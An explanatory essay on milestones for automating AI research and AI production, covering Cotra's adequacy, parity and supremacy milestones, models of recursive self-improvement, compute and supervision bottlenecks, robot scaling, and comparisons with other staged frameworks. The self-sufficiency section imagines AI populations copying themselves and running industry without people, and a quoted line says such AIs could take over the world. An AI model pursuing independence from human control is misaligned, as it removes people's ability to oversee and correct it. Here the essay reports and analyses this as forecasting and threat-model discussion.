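Turning these distances into time requires assuming a rate of improvement. Suppose the AIs in the three-task example first manage to choose a direction in 40 days, and the time they need then halves every year. They would reach parity a little over two years after adequacy, the January milestone about 19 months after that, and the edge of supremacy another seven months later.

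The gap between adequacy and parity depends as much on how slow AIs are when they first succeed at a task as on how quickly they improve. AIs might be unable to choose directions for years, while getting better at everything else, and then do it in 8 days the first time they succeed. In that case, adequacy and parity would arrive together. A task that AIs can't do for a long time delays adequacy, but it lengthens the gap to parity only if they start out very slow at it and improve gradually.

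Better coding would hardly help. If the AIs at parity cut their coding time from half a day to a quarter of a day, their total would fall from 9 days to 8.75. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slow parts of a process limit how much you gain by speeding up the rest. Even if coding and experiments took no time, the people on the team would still need 2 days to choose a direction, so uplift could never exceed five.

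Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same arithmetic to the algorithms that go into an AI system. When a system needs two processes whose compute requirements add up, its overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If AI improves only the second process, progress comes in a "growth spurt" and then stalls, because the first accounts for nearly all the remaining compute. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can only get twice as efficient. A forecaster who extrapolated from such a spurt would probably predict supremacy too soon after parity.

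Economists call tasks like this weak links, and many expect them to remain for a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He and Christopher Tonetti built a model in which the production of both goods and ideas is automated over time, and calibrated it to historical data. They find that growth accelerates, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks people still do limit output even after machines have taken over most of the others. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that, by their figures, output would be only 4% higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth might be detectable some time after 2100.

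Other work using the same kind of model reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating only some tasks could still raise output massively, because AI would do many orders of magnitude more work on them. ρ would have to be below about −2 to prevent this, which is perhaps outside the range economists find plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

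These disagreements are mostly about how fast a team that still includes people can work, and a fast pace doesn't make AIs adequate. But if AIs speed up AI research, they should also shorten the wait for a system that can do the stubborn task. The economists' calibration may be a poor guide to the length of that wait, because it is based on past automation across a whole economy, while this task belongs to a single field where companies are trying hard to automate it.

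### More copies

Unlike people, AIs can be copied, so running more of them may make up for their slowness. If five groups of the AIs that need 41 days per unit worked on five different directions, together they would finish a unit every 8.2 days on average, faster than the people alone. The AIs would have gone from bare adequacy to parity without any improvement in their abilities.

That calculation assumes that all five groups do something useful and different. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models overstate the benefit of adding researchers, because in them doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress up by the same proportion. In practice, two teams may duplicate each other's work by discovering the same algorithm. Experiments also contain steps that must wait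 for earlier steps, and many researchers must divide up the work and learn from each other's results. Trammell therefore treats the ability to work in parallel as a technology in its own right, which limits how much research effort is useful at any moment.

New copies of an AI can start with everything the old ones knew and can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell thinks the switch from human to machine researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Copies of one model also share its biases, though. He suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Shared biases seem especially likely to be a problem in choosing research directions, because five groups with the same tastes may well choose the same one.

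The ceiling affects people too. Benjamin Jones's figure of 225 assumes that money moves to the tasks that remain. In his example, those tasks start with a fifteenth of the budget. If they kept only that share, making everything else instantaneous would make research fifteen times as fast. The other factor of fifteen comes from spending the whole budget on them. But fifteen times as many people may not choose a direction fifteen times as fast. In that case, uplift would be much smaller than 225, and the distance from parity to supremacy would shrink too.

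Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied where this ceiling lies. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. This could show at what point extra copies stop helping.

### A fixed supply of chips

Copies and experiments both need computing power, and a shortage of it has an odd effect on the milestones. If experiments in the three-task example took 92 days for anyone because they had to wait for chips, the people alone would need 100 days per unit and the team would need 94.5. AIs that take 20 days to choose a direction would need 112.5 days alone.

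Removing the people would slow the team by 16%, and removing the AIs would slow it by about 5.5%. The AIs easily pass Cotra's January test but fall short of parity, even though they are just as uneven as before. When everyone spends most of their time waiting for computers, removing either group makes little difference. Cotra's ordering therefore depends on computing power not being the overwhelming constraint.

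Evidence is mixed on how well research labour can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this for AI companies and gets two very different results. Labour and computing power are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but the elasticity of substitution is about zero in a model that allows for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest systems, so extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. The data on computing power and wages were limited, and neither estimate is firm.

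The forum post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* contains an informal estimate that lies in between. It is a guess, based partly on poll questions, that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. If experiments were the only constraint, they would presumably work about ten times slower.

Forethought uses the CES formula to calculate how fast progress could get with unlimited AI labour and no new chips. When labour and computing power have equal weight, the ceiling is (1/2)^(1/ρ) times today's pace. An estimate of ρ from American manufacturing, about −0.4, gives a ceiling of about 6. The economic estimates that Forethought cites range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to about 100. If today's pace is roughly what people could manage alone, even the lowest ceiling allows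 an uplift above 4/3. AI research would resemble the lab with the 92-day experiments only if the elasticity were at or near zero.

Forethought doubts that even the manufacturing figure carries over to AI research, and guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. One reason is that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. Another is that researchers can take whichever of several routes to better AI needs the least computing power. Forethought also argues that the largest experiments are not the bottleneck. Over the past ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments near that scale has fallen. If such experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought holds that it did not. This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, though companies may have compensated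 for the drop in large experiments by hiring more researchers.

### The cost of supervision

People also take time to supervise AIs, and that brings supremacy closer. In the original three-task example, if the people spend a day per unit checking the AIs' code and experiments, the team needs 4 days. The AIs alone would skip the check, so if they took 2.5 days to choose a direction, they would finish in 3.5 days. They would then have reached supremacy while people were still better at one of the three tasks.

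Checking doesn't affect parity, because neither the people alone nor the AIs alone would do any. If checking took seven days instead of one, the team would need 10 days per unit, no less than its people would need alone, and there would be no gap between parity and supremacy.

This assumes that the checks find nothing that affects output. If they catch faults that would later delay work by more than a day per unit, the AIs are slower without the people who do the checking. But a check may reveal that a new system is dangerous, and a measure of research progress doesn't include that benefit. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, with less time for human review. A company with thorough safety checks could reach supremacy earlier than a careless rival with identical AIs, simply because its people slow it down more.

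## How would automated AI research lead to automated AI production?

Cotra singles out AI research and AI production because research makes each AI system more capable, and production supplies the chips and power to run more copies of it. Every sector, including these two, can then use more capable and cheaper AIs. By contrast, automating the drug industry would bring more drugs but do little to automate farming.

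In her April post on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that the millions of AI researchers she expects at research parity would speed up progress so much that research supremacy would soon follow. The resulting AIs could learn new skills, such as operating a robot, mining or making semiconductors, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Reaching the production milestones would then mainly require putting AIs in enough places and building enough actuators, the motors and robot limbs through which software moves things. The milestones' definitions don't guarantee any of these steps.

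### Where the millions come from

A rough calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* supports the figure of millions. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that counts as one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. If this estimate were off by a factor of ten, the number would be 2 million or 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of people.

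The calculation uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for its customers. It also assumes that AIs as good as human experts would cost no more to run than present ones. AIs could reach parity without being that good, since people may still be better at many subtasks. Twenty million AIs that all struggle to choose a research direction would be less useful than twenty million human researchers, so the biggest speedup may come some time after parity.

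### When progress in software feeds on itself

A larger workforce speeds up research, but research may not keep accelerating. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined whether it would keep accelerating if the supply of chips stopped growing once AI could do all AI research. They define software as everything except the hardware, including training methods and data. Better software would mean more and better AI researchers, but each improvement would also use up some of the easier ideas.

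They describe the balance with a number, r, which is how many times the level of the software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, doubling that effort more than doubles the level of the software, and progress feeds on itself.

Suppose r is 3, meaning that software efficiency doubles three times whenever cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the AI workforce, so the next one takes only 1.26/2, or 63%, as long. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take about 19, 12, 7.5 and 4.7 days. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research as the last and takes 35% longer, even with twice the workforce.

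Eth and Davidson draw on central estimates of r that Epoch AI made for five fields:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems, and its estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. These figures leave out some sources of progress, such as getting more from a model after its training. Allowing for those, their best guess was about 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments and a fixed supply would slow research. They put the chance of a software explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no deliberate slowdown.

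*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites newer estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, for three fields of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. The newer estimates are not independent confirmation, because Eth and Davidson are among the paper's authors and the estimates, like the one for image recognition, measure research effort by counting people who publish papers. Two of the three uncertainty ranges also extend below 1.

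All these estimates may be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing quickly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Eth and Davidson suspect that each new scale of hardware brought its own easy improvements, which would run out if the hardware stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, so with a fixed supply of chips, capability would stop rising however good the algorithms became.

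Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for some models. That would delay an explosion but need not prevent one if each run is shorter than the last. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into eight months. However, efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to improve the model, so r has to stay above 1 even though fewer of the gains go into making the model better.

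AI research could go from parity to supremacy even with r below 1. In a lab with an uplift of ten, the AIs alone would have to become about ten times faster than they were at parity, which is a little over three doublings. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, four doublings would take less than seven months. On the same assumptions, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to today's annual progress from software and hardware combined. But the gains would have to extend to the tasks that AIs are worst at, and slow progress on just one of them could delay supremacy for much longer.

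### Is the loop strong enough yet?

People still do an important part of AI research, so a test that assumes full automation can't show whether progress already feeds on itself. Cunningham and colleagues, in the September 2026 version of their paper, derive a condition that applies to the present. They ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour or training compute. Three numbers, multiplied together, have to exceed 1:

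- how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the third at 6.5, based on the relation between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. The second number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

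The actual return seems to have been lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of it, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. That works out to about 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would make the return 2% to 4% per point.

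However, Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably increasing, so the current return may be higher than the average. If it had climbed steadily from zero over those 16 points, it would now be about twice its average. A fourfold gain would then put it at 17% or 18%, above the threshold, while a twofold gain would put it at about 9%, below it. Whether the return exceeds the threshold therefore depends heavily on how well engineers judge their own productivity.

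In another of their formulas, the second number equals the share of research spending that goes on running AIs, multiplied by a factor that earlier estimates put between 0.15 and 0.3. Reaching the threshold would require about half of all research spending to go on running AIs if the factor is 0.3, and essentially all of it if the factor is 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on that share. OpenAI said in July that the part of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it could have grown from a very small base.

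These results don't contradict Eth and Davidson's, which concern what happens after AIs have taken over all the research. But in Eth and Davidson's model, a value of 1 for the first number is the borderline between an explosion and a fizzle. The two measures differ slightly, because Cunningham and colleagues count computing power for experiments as part of research effort. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues' figures give less reason to expect full automation to set off an explosion.

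Drawing on evidence from later in 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* judges that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. It cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. AIs are therefore doing much more of the work, but this figure doesn't measure how much extra research another ECI point makes possible.

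There is also some evidence that AI's contributions run out quickly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the widespread observation that agents optimising an algorithm find only the easy improvements, like a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps, and METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% speedup took people 16 hours of work. The AI models started from an already highly optimised record. According to the news site The Decoder, AI agents have so far made only small contributions.

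Two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper discuss its limits in a note for METR (2026). They call the effect of more capable AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### From research skill to physical skill

Even if AI research accelerated by itself, robots might hardly improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for self-sustaining progress in algorithms. AI could therefore keep improving at software and mathematics while improving slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything.

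Cotra's sequence depends on the AI researchers discovering a way to learn from very little data, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility that an AI trying only to improve its benchmark scores might come across an algorithm that learns quickly and keeps learning while in use. But they think research agents may remain bad at finding this kind of breakthrough.

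In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan debated whether such an algorithm could replace experience. Narayanan argues that AI has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations. This is slow because developers have to wait for failures before the AI can learn from them, and because people may not want to be test subjects while it learns. He also finds AI research assistants more useful than shopping agents, because a poor report does less harm than a wrong purchase.

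Cotra replied that an AI might learn most of the skills it needed from games, code and other simulated settings, and from work inside the AI company, then transfer them to the outside world. In that case the public would see few early versions, and the finished system would arrive with abilities that nobody had prepared for. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would an agent that shopped reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell. He had seen no evidence that more computing power alone could make agents reliable.

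His argument applies only partly to AI production. A chip company can test robots on its own production lines, so it doesn't need members of the public to volunteer for tests. But mistakes on those lines are expensive, and nobody can know whether a repair will last until the machine has run for a while. An AI that learns quickly would need fewer failures to learn from, but it would still have to wait for them to happen.

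They also disagree about which part of the economy matters. Narayanan expects AI to transform companies gradually, over decades. Cotra accepts that the most cautious industries will resist AI for a long time, but she is concerned with where the first explosive consequences will appear. A slow hospital or law firm doesn't delay AI production if chip factories automate quickly. She expects they will, because the AI industry is lightly regulated and open to new technology, and AI companies could try to take over the work of suppliers that automate too slowly.

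### Robots that build robots

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and that explosive industrial expansion would then be likely. This expansion would come from a second feedback loop, in which robots build factories that make more robots and chips, which are then used to build more factories. Industry could then grow without waiting for more human workers. The paper concedes that technology would advance less explosively wherever it depends on slow or expensive experiments.

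Cunningham and colleagues include a loop of this kind in their model. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute, which makes AI more capable. With their figure of 6.5, one more ECI point would have to raise output by about 15% for this loop to sustain itself alone. The world economy is far from that. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. This is weak evidence about an economy in which robots can do most jobs, but it shows that the loop hasn't started on a large scale.

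The speed of an industrial explosion depends on how quickly the number of robots doubles. In their debate, Cotra and Lee considered a case in which annual production of capable humanoid robots doubles every year. Starting from 10,000 a year, roughly Cotra's figure for current production, factories would have made a million robots after seven years and 100 million within fourteen. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Lee talks of 100 million to a billion and expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get there from a first good prototype, so yearly doubling would roughly fit his forecast. Robots would have to shorten the doubling time for expansion to be much faster, and they can't do that until they are good enough to work in the factories.

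Lee doubts that existing humanoids are good enough to start the count. Their hands have far less sense of touch than human hands, and the robots break down too often. If robots lasted only a week, factories making 100 million a year would keep about two million working at any time. Cotra thinks that poor brains hold robots back more than poor bodies do, in which case better AI could make the existing robots useful almost immediately. If Lee is right, the AIs would first have to design better bodies and test whether they last.

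### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a direct test of AI production. It would consist of AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. This population could keep copying itself without people "indefinitely", by which she means until it approaches hard physical limits.

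To keep running on hardware like today's, the AIs would need robots to constantly maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips, and eventually to replace everything that wore out. To grow, the AIs might at first make themselves smaller so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once they could shrink no further, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants.

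Growth over many orders of magnitude would be harder still. The AIs would need new materials and energy sources whenever the old ones became unsustainable. They would probably have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and they might need protection against events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks all this would require science well beyond what people know now. The AIs might end up running on microscopic machines that reproduce within hours, as bacteria do.

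Deployment matters as much as capability because the AIs have to survive the period just after people disappear. If people had still been running the power plants, the AIs would have to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed. They might find a creative solution, but two equally capable AI populations could fare very differently depending on how many robots were already at work. Cotra also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd tasks, and nobody knows whether those people are replaceable.

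She places production supremacy well after barely self-sufficient AI, but she doesn't say how self-sufficiency relates to production adequacy. Self-sufficiency can't come before adequacy, because AIs that keep copying themselves without people must at some point make chips, or whatever replaces chips, without people. Adequacy requires much less, since any output counts. Robots might make a few chips from the silicon and spare parts in the warehouses, then stop for good when they ran out of a part that only people could make.

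Suppose the AIs run on ten million chips, and a fifth of the chips fail each year. Industry has to make two million chips a year to keep the number of AIs steady, although making just ten chips a year would count as adequacy. Fewer AIs would need fewer replacement chips, but there would still have to be enough AIs to run every mine, factory and power plant they depended on, so an industry making ten chips a year would probably collapse.

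The longer AI production has to last to count as adequate, the closer adequacy comes to self-sufficiency. Warehouses might supply a factory for a month, but over thirty years the AIs would have to replace nearly every machine they used, and by then they would be close to self-sufficient. Self-sufficiency could come before or after production parity. The AIs might be able to grow slowly by themselves while people without AIs could still make far more chips, or the AIs might outproduce people for several years using equipment they couldn't replace.

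Weaker versions of the milestone allow some people to remain. Cotra asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled workers, directed by an AI through cameras and earpieces, might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. If industry needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there for the 1% of the work that robots can't do, and the same is true of crawl spaces and telephone poles all over the world.

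### Could production adequacy come before research supremacy?

Cotra's April sequence puts research supremacy first, but the definitions allow the opposite order. Robots could run mines and fabs by themselves for years while human researchers still contributed slightly more than they cost, which would rule out research supremacy.

Her comments to Lee make the opposite order easier to imagine. She said that when she forecasts self-sufficient AI, she assumes companies will automate software and physical work in parallel. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can easily supply, so it would be profitable to train AIs on what TSMC's workers know. Those AIs would learn physical work by training on it directly, so they wouldn't need the very fast learning that comes from automated research in her April sequence.

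But the pursuit of profit may not lead companies to automate production fully. Lee points out that for most tasks a simple, cheap robot can do 90% of the work if a person puts the box of parts beside it. A company gains little by replacing that person, but as long as the work can't continue without a person, the output without people is zero. Production adequacy requires AIs and robots to do every indispensable job in several very different industries, and companies could automate for decades and still leave a few of those jobs in each industry to people.

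Production adequacy would most plausibly come first if AI research stalled around parity while robots kept improving. If research accelerates as Cotra expects, her order is much more likely, because a company can copy a better AI researcher onto all its chips almost at once but has to build robots one at a time and ship them to mines.

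## How do the six milestones compare with other staged frameworks?

Many people have divided the path to powerful AI into stages, but they rarely use the same terms. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reviewed 28 works on self-improving AI, the earliest from 1965, and found that nobody else adopted most of their terms.

Several groups use the acronym ASARA for AI systems that automate AI research and development, but they define it differently. Eth and Davidson meant AI that could stand in for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. A later paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden required 30 AIs for every human researcher, each as capable as that researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, told the people they interviewed that it meant AI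 able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models, a standard that coding assistants had arguably met already. They chose the broad wording to avoid leading the participants. A comparison with Cotra's framework therefore has to start from the definitions rather than the names.

### From superhuman coder to Automated Coder

Cotra's research milestones most closely resemble the sequence of AI abilities that the AI Futures Project uses in its forecasts. The project published an early version in April 2025 with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at every cognitive task.

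The first stage in that version was the superhuman coder, as defined in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include implementing an experiment, but not coming up with it or deciding which experiment to run first. A company with 100 engineers could therefore run 3,000 agents, which together would do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer.

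In December 2025 the project introduced a new model of AI progress. Its first stage, the Automated Coder, can replace a company's whole coding staff, which is a far lower bar. To qualify, AIs using at most 5% of a present-day AI company's computing power must let it progress as fast without human coders as it would with its human coders and no AI. At the company with 100 engineers, the AIs only have to do the work of those 100 people.

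Lifland and Jurkovic thought AI might cross that gap quickly, despite how large it looks. Lifland's median estimate for getting from human speed and cost to the superhuman coder's was about seven months at the 2024 pace of progress, with an 80% range from one month to four years. A date for one kind of coder is therefore only a rough guide to the date for the other.

The Automated Coder milestone uses a removal test. If H and A stand for human and AI coders only, the milestone arrives when Y(0,A) reaches Y(H,0), the threshold for parity. The project also settles two matters that Cotra leaves open. It fixes the AIs' share of the computing power, and it uses a present-day company as the human baseline, so nobody can reach the milestone by laying off coders or letting their skills fade. The test removes only the coders, and researchers still decide what to build, so reaching the milestone doesn't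 show whether AI research would continue without people.

### The rungs above coding

To get from coding to research, AIs need what the project calls research taste, or skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The model's forecasts depend heavily on how fast AIs acquire it. On the AI Futures Project blog, one forecaster reports that lowering this rate from 3.0 to 2.1 in a colleague's version of the model increases the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

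From this level up, the ladder compares AI with human experts. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has the research taste of the top human researcher and can automate all of AI research. The project has defined a SAR in several ways. Cunningham quotes AI 2027, in which a SAR does the best researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. He also quotes a December 2025 version, which requires a SAR to be 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents, and with expertise diverse enough to match other top researchers with complementary skills.

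The next stage is the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which is twice as far above the top researcher at an AI company as that researcher is above the company's median researcher. If the top researcher were three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR would be six above the top researcher, or nine above the median.

The last two stages cover virtually all cognitive tasks. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good at these tasks as the top human experts. The model's rough test for TED-AI is whether it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

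| Rung | What the AI has to match or beat | Nearest point on Cotra's research scale |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (AI 2027) | 30 agents per human engineer, each 30 times as fast as the best one | Far past parity in coding, but no milestone for research as a whole |
| Automated Coder | A company's coders working without AI | The edge of parity in coding, but no milestone for research as a whole |
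| SAR | The top human researcher | Past parity, and at or near supremacy |
| SIAR | A standard far above the top researcher | Very probably past supremacy |
| TED-AI | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Adequacy, and more if it is cheap enough to run |
| ASI | A standard far above the best humans | Supremacy, on the same condition |

No stage in this framework corresponds to research parity, which should fall somewhere between the Automated Coder and the SAR. In the earlier example of a team with three tasks, the AIs reached parity once they took less than 9 days to choose a research direction. People took only 2 days, but the AIs' fast coding made up for the difference. AIs that slow at choosing are far short of a SAR, which would take no more than 2 days. At 2 days, the AIs in the example would be at the threshold of supremacy.

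It is less clear whether a SAR crosses that threshold. The project also describes it as making all human researchers obsolete, which suggests that people would add nothing. But a researcher who notices what every copy of the AI overlooks could still be worth employing. Requiring the copies to have diverse expertise makes such shared oversights less likely, though they may still have the same biases.

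TED-AI is harder to place. An AI as good as every kind of expert could presumably do all of AI research, so it would be adequate. But if it cost far more to run than the people it replaced, a lab might lose more by removing its people than by removing its AIs, and parity would require a cheaper version. TED-AI also probably requires more ability than a SAR, which could be poor at tasks such as vision that AI research hardly needs. On thezvi, Mowshowitz expects people to use a SAR to build better AIs and so reach a TED-AI quickly. He applies the word "superintelligence" to both, while the project reserves it for the highest level.

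No level on the ladder corresponds to the production milestones. Even ASI is a standard for cognitive tasks, so it could exist in a world with too few robots to run a single mine. Cotra writes in her Planned Obsolescence post that AIs at production supremacy could trivially take over the world if they wanted to. That claim depends on the AIs' control of industry as well as on their intelligence.

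### A misread milestone

People can misunderstand a milestone defined by abilities if they disagree about which abilities it includes. Soon after AI 2027 came out, one critic used Amdahl's law to argue that the work AIs couldn't yet do would limit the acceleration in the scenario. In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt said he understood a SAR to be better than people at basically everything except vision. The critic would never have guessed that meaning, and agreed that the objection had depended mainly on misunderstanding the milestones.

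Greenblatt then conceded that a SAR would not strictly have to be so broad, but said it would probably be competitive with the best experts at nearly everything, because he expects most areas to be fully automated at around the same time. One of the forecasters replied that the SAR stage should cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to improve AI's research abilities. The forecaster had not put much effort into defining the boundary, and was unsure whether using new models to generate training data counted.

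On the broad reading, the objection fails by definition, because AIs can do every part of the job and no human part is left to slow them down. But a broader job takes longer to master, so the bottleneck instead delays when AI reaches the milestone. The critic still wanted to consider whether the scenario's estimates of those delays were right, especially for the early stages. One AI 2027 author replied that the analysis already took bottlenecks into account, but stressed how uncertain it all was.

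Cotra's removal test avoids this misunderstanding because it needs no list of abilities. If AIs can't do an essential task, they haven't reached adequacy, even if nobody thought to list that task. People would still have to agree on what counts as AI research.

### Percentiles and autonomy

Google DeepMind's framework covers all kinds of cognitive work. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, gives an AI system one rating for its performance and another for how independently it works, and the two needn't match. Each scale has six levels, which the table shows side by side.

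| Level | Performance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | No AI: a person does everything |
| 1 | Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Tool: a person controls the task and automates small parts of it |
| 2 | Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Consultant: the AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it |
| 3 | Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Collaborator: the person and the AI work as equals |
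| 4 | Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Expert: the AI leads, with guidance or some help from a person |
| 5 | Superhuman: better than everyone | Agent: the AI works fully autonomously |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so an AI that writes English is compared only with adults who are fluent and literate in English. A narrow system is rated on its own task. Stockfish, for example, is superhuman at chess. A general system must meet the standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the first general level and no general system any higher. They rated systems by capability, whether or not anyone had deployed them, because legal or social obstacles might delay deployment.

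The performance levels in "Levels of AGI" don't correspond to research adequacy. An AI would be rated Virtuoso if it outperformed 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, even if it couldn't do one task that research requires. AI research would then stop if the people left. An AI rated only Emerging, well below the median expert at everything, might still be adequate if it could do each essential task at all, though research would continue very slowly and wastefully.

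Parity doesn't correspond to a percentile either. A percentile compares an AI with individual people, while a sector's output also depends on how many AIs there are, what they cost and how well they work together. Ten thousand AIs of median ability might easily outproduce a thousand experts, or they might produce less because they all pursue the same bad idea.

The autonomy scale is closer to the removal test because it describes how people and AI share the work. Morris and colleagues think that better performance makes higher autonomy possible, but that people may sensibly choose less of it. A lab at research parity could therefore keep its AIs at the level of Collaborator, but Cotra's milestones depend on how much those AIs would produce if the lab had to let them work as Agents.

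### Kinds of work and lengths of task

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff five levels of AI, sorted by the kind of work it does. The first level is chatbots. Next come reasoners, which solve problems about as well as people, and then agents, which can take actions. The top two levels are innovators, which aid invention, and organisations, which do the work of an entire organisation.

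Only the top level is close to one of Cotra's milestones. An AI that could do all the work of an AI company would satisfy research adequacy, and its speed and cost would determine whether it also reached parity. The level below is much vaguer, because ordinary software has aided invention for decades and the levels, as Bloomberg reported them, include no measure of how much help an AI must give to qualify.

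OpenAI now also uses two stages specific to research. Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that the company announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026 and aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028. The intern does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Since people still direct it, a system could fit this description whether or not it could continue without them.

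Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed a continuous scale in 2023 because he thought AGI was becoming less useful as a single threshold. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each. A one-hour AGI, for example, would have to beat experts who get an hour per task. The AI has no time limit.

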